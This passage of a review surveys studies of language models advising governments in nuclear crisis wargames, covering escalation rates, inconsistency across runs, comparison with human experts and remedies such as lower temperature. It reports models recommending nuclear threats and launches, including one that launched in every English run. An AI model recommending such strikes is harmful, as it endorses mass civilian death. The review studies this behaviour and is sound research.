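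The deadline comparison has a related weakness, which Payne acknowledges. The games with deadlines used different stories from the games without them, and two of those stories threatened the country with destruction. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The 95% figure also needs careful interpretation, because it includes the threats at 850 and 950 as well as actual strikes, and accidents could raise a side's highest step.

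### Models that advise a government

Jensen and colleagues at Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked eight models to recommend an action for a named country. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Varying the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

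| Type of scenario | Number | Choice | Prompts with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | No escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | Cooperate with an agreement or refuse | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | How strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme | 63% |
| Proliferation | 25 | Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 99% |

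In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these recommended only threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of answers recommending no escalation (58%), but also the highest share recommending nuclear use (1.9%).

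Models that were restrained in a crisis were not always cooperative on arms control. Claude, one of the least forceful models in a crisis, refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini refused in 69% of its answers. The models hardly differed on proliferation, and at least 99% of each model's answers were against seeking nuclear weapons.

When given the same escalation prompt repeatedly, models sometimes recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This happened for 24% of the prompts, with rates of 13% for Gemini and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the variation, but the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions in the list.

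The nuclear share also depended on the country being advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) found a similar effect in a small informal test of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in the same scenario.

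Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change when the added option was a strategic strike.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports far more recommendations to launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a country that could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt presented the task as an academic game, told the model that the leaders it advised expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often three of the models recommended a launch, out of 30 runs in each case.

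| Model and language of the prompt | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, English | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, English | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |

The language in which Sonnet reasoned mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the winning scenario, with an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs without an instruction about which language to reason in, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text links nuclear weapons more closely to their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check this.

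All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It always recommended a launch in response to Touchent's English prompts, seldom recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, and behaved very differently in Payne's two sets of games. A launch rate from one simulation is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would advise in another.

### Variation in free-form advice

Real advisers write out their recommendations instead of choosing from a list. Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise a US president in free text about a crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair with BERTScore, software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning:

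inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity)

To interpret the scores, the researchers first scored other texts that they had changed in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning, and the crisis advice from all five models scored above that.

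One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a hotline between the two governments, $200 million for automated defences, and permission to use flares and other non-lethal measures. The plans differ, but both combine diplomacy with stronger defences, so a high score does not mean that one answer is safe and the other dangerous.

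Rewording the prompt also changed the advice. For most models, 20 versions of a prompt with the same meaning, run at a temperature of 0, produced about as much variation as one prompt repeated at a temperature of 0.2. Two people on a president's staff could therefore get different plans by phrasing the same question differently. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but in Jensen and colleagues' results, newer models also changed their recommendations between runs.

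### Comparison with human experts

The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players, so their results cannot show whether people would have escalated less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares people and models most directly. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a fictional confrontation near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in separate games. The teams first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. The teams had no nuclear options.

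For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts by this measure. The results on aggression were mixed, although Payne cites the study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. In the second part of the game, the models were not clearly more or less aggressive than the experts.

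The models were worse at representing disagreement. Their simulated team discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. A leader who used such a simulation to gather competing opinions might get only one. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that even a model that reproduced human decisions would not capture how strangely people can behave.

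### Where escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), League and Dawson argued that nobody yet knows whether escalation is caused by the model, the prompt or the design of the game. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. At first, the players set their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

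Other analysts, including Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame the escalation on training text that contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson's games suggest that the objective matters more, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu, so the menu could be another cause. A better experiment would run the same model many times in each of four versions, pairing a set objective or none with a menu or free-form moves. Repeating this with several models would show how much the results depend on the model.

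The software that decides what happens after each move may also contribute to escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication". In Rivera and colleagues' games, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of events that every nation read. If it exaggerated a minor incident, the nations could have responded to a threat none of them intended.

### Reducing escalation

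Elbaum and Panter tested simple remedies for escalation by rerunning a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They lowered the model's temperature or told it to write down its thoughts on a particular subject before acting. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The table gives the average score per nation over ten games in each condition.

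| Condition | Escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on balancing objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of escalation research to the prompt lowered the escalation score by only 8%. The instruction to reflect on de-escalation eliminated nuclear actions, but there had been only about six across the ten original games. Some escalation remained in every condition.

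Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers vary less, so it helps when the dangerous answer is rare. It would not have helped with GPT-5.2 in Touchent's English prompts, where launching was the usual answer. An instruction to consider de-escalation might work better there, but Elbaum and Panter did not test such an instruction on larger models.

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Matlin, by contrast, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can check. One small model in one game is too little evidence to settle this disagreement.

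Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a country that surrendered at the first threat would score very well on escalation. The officer asking how to deter a Russian attack needs options that discourage it without provoking a war, but this score measures only the risk of provocation.
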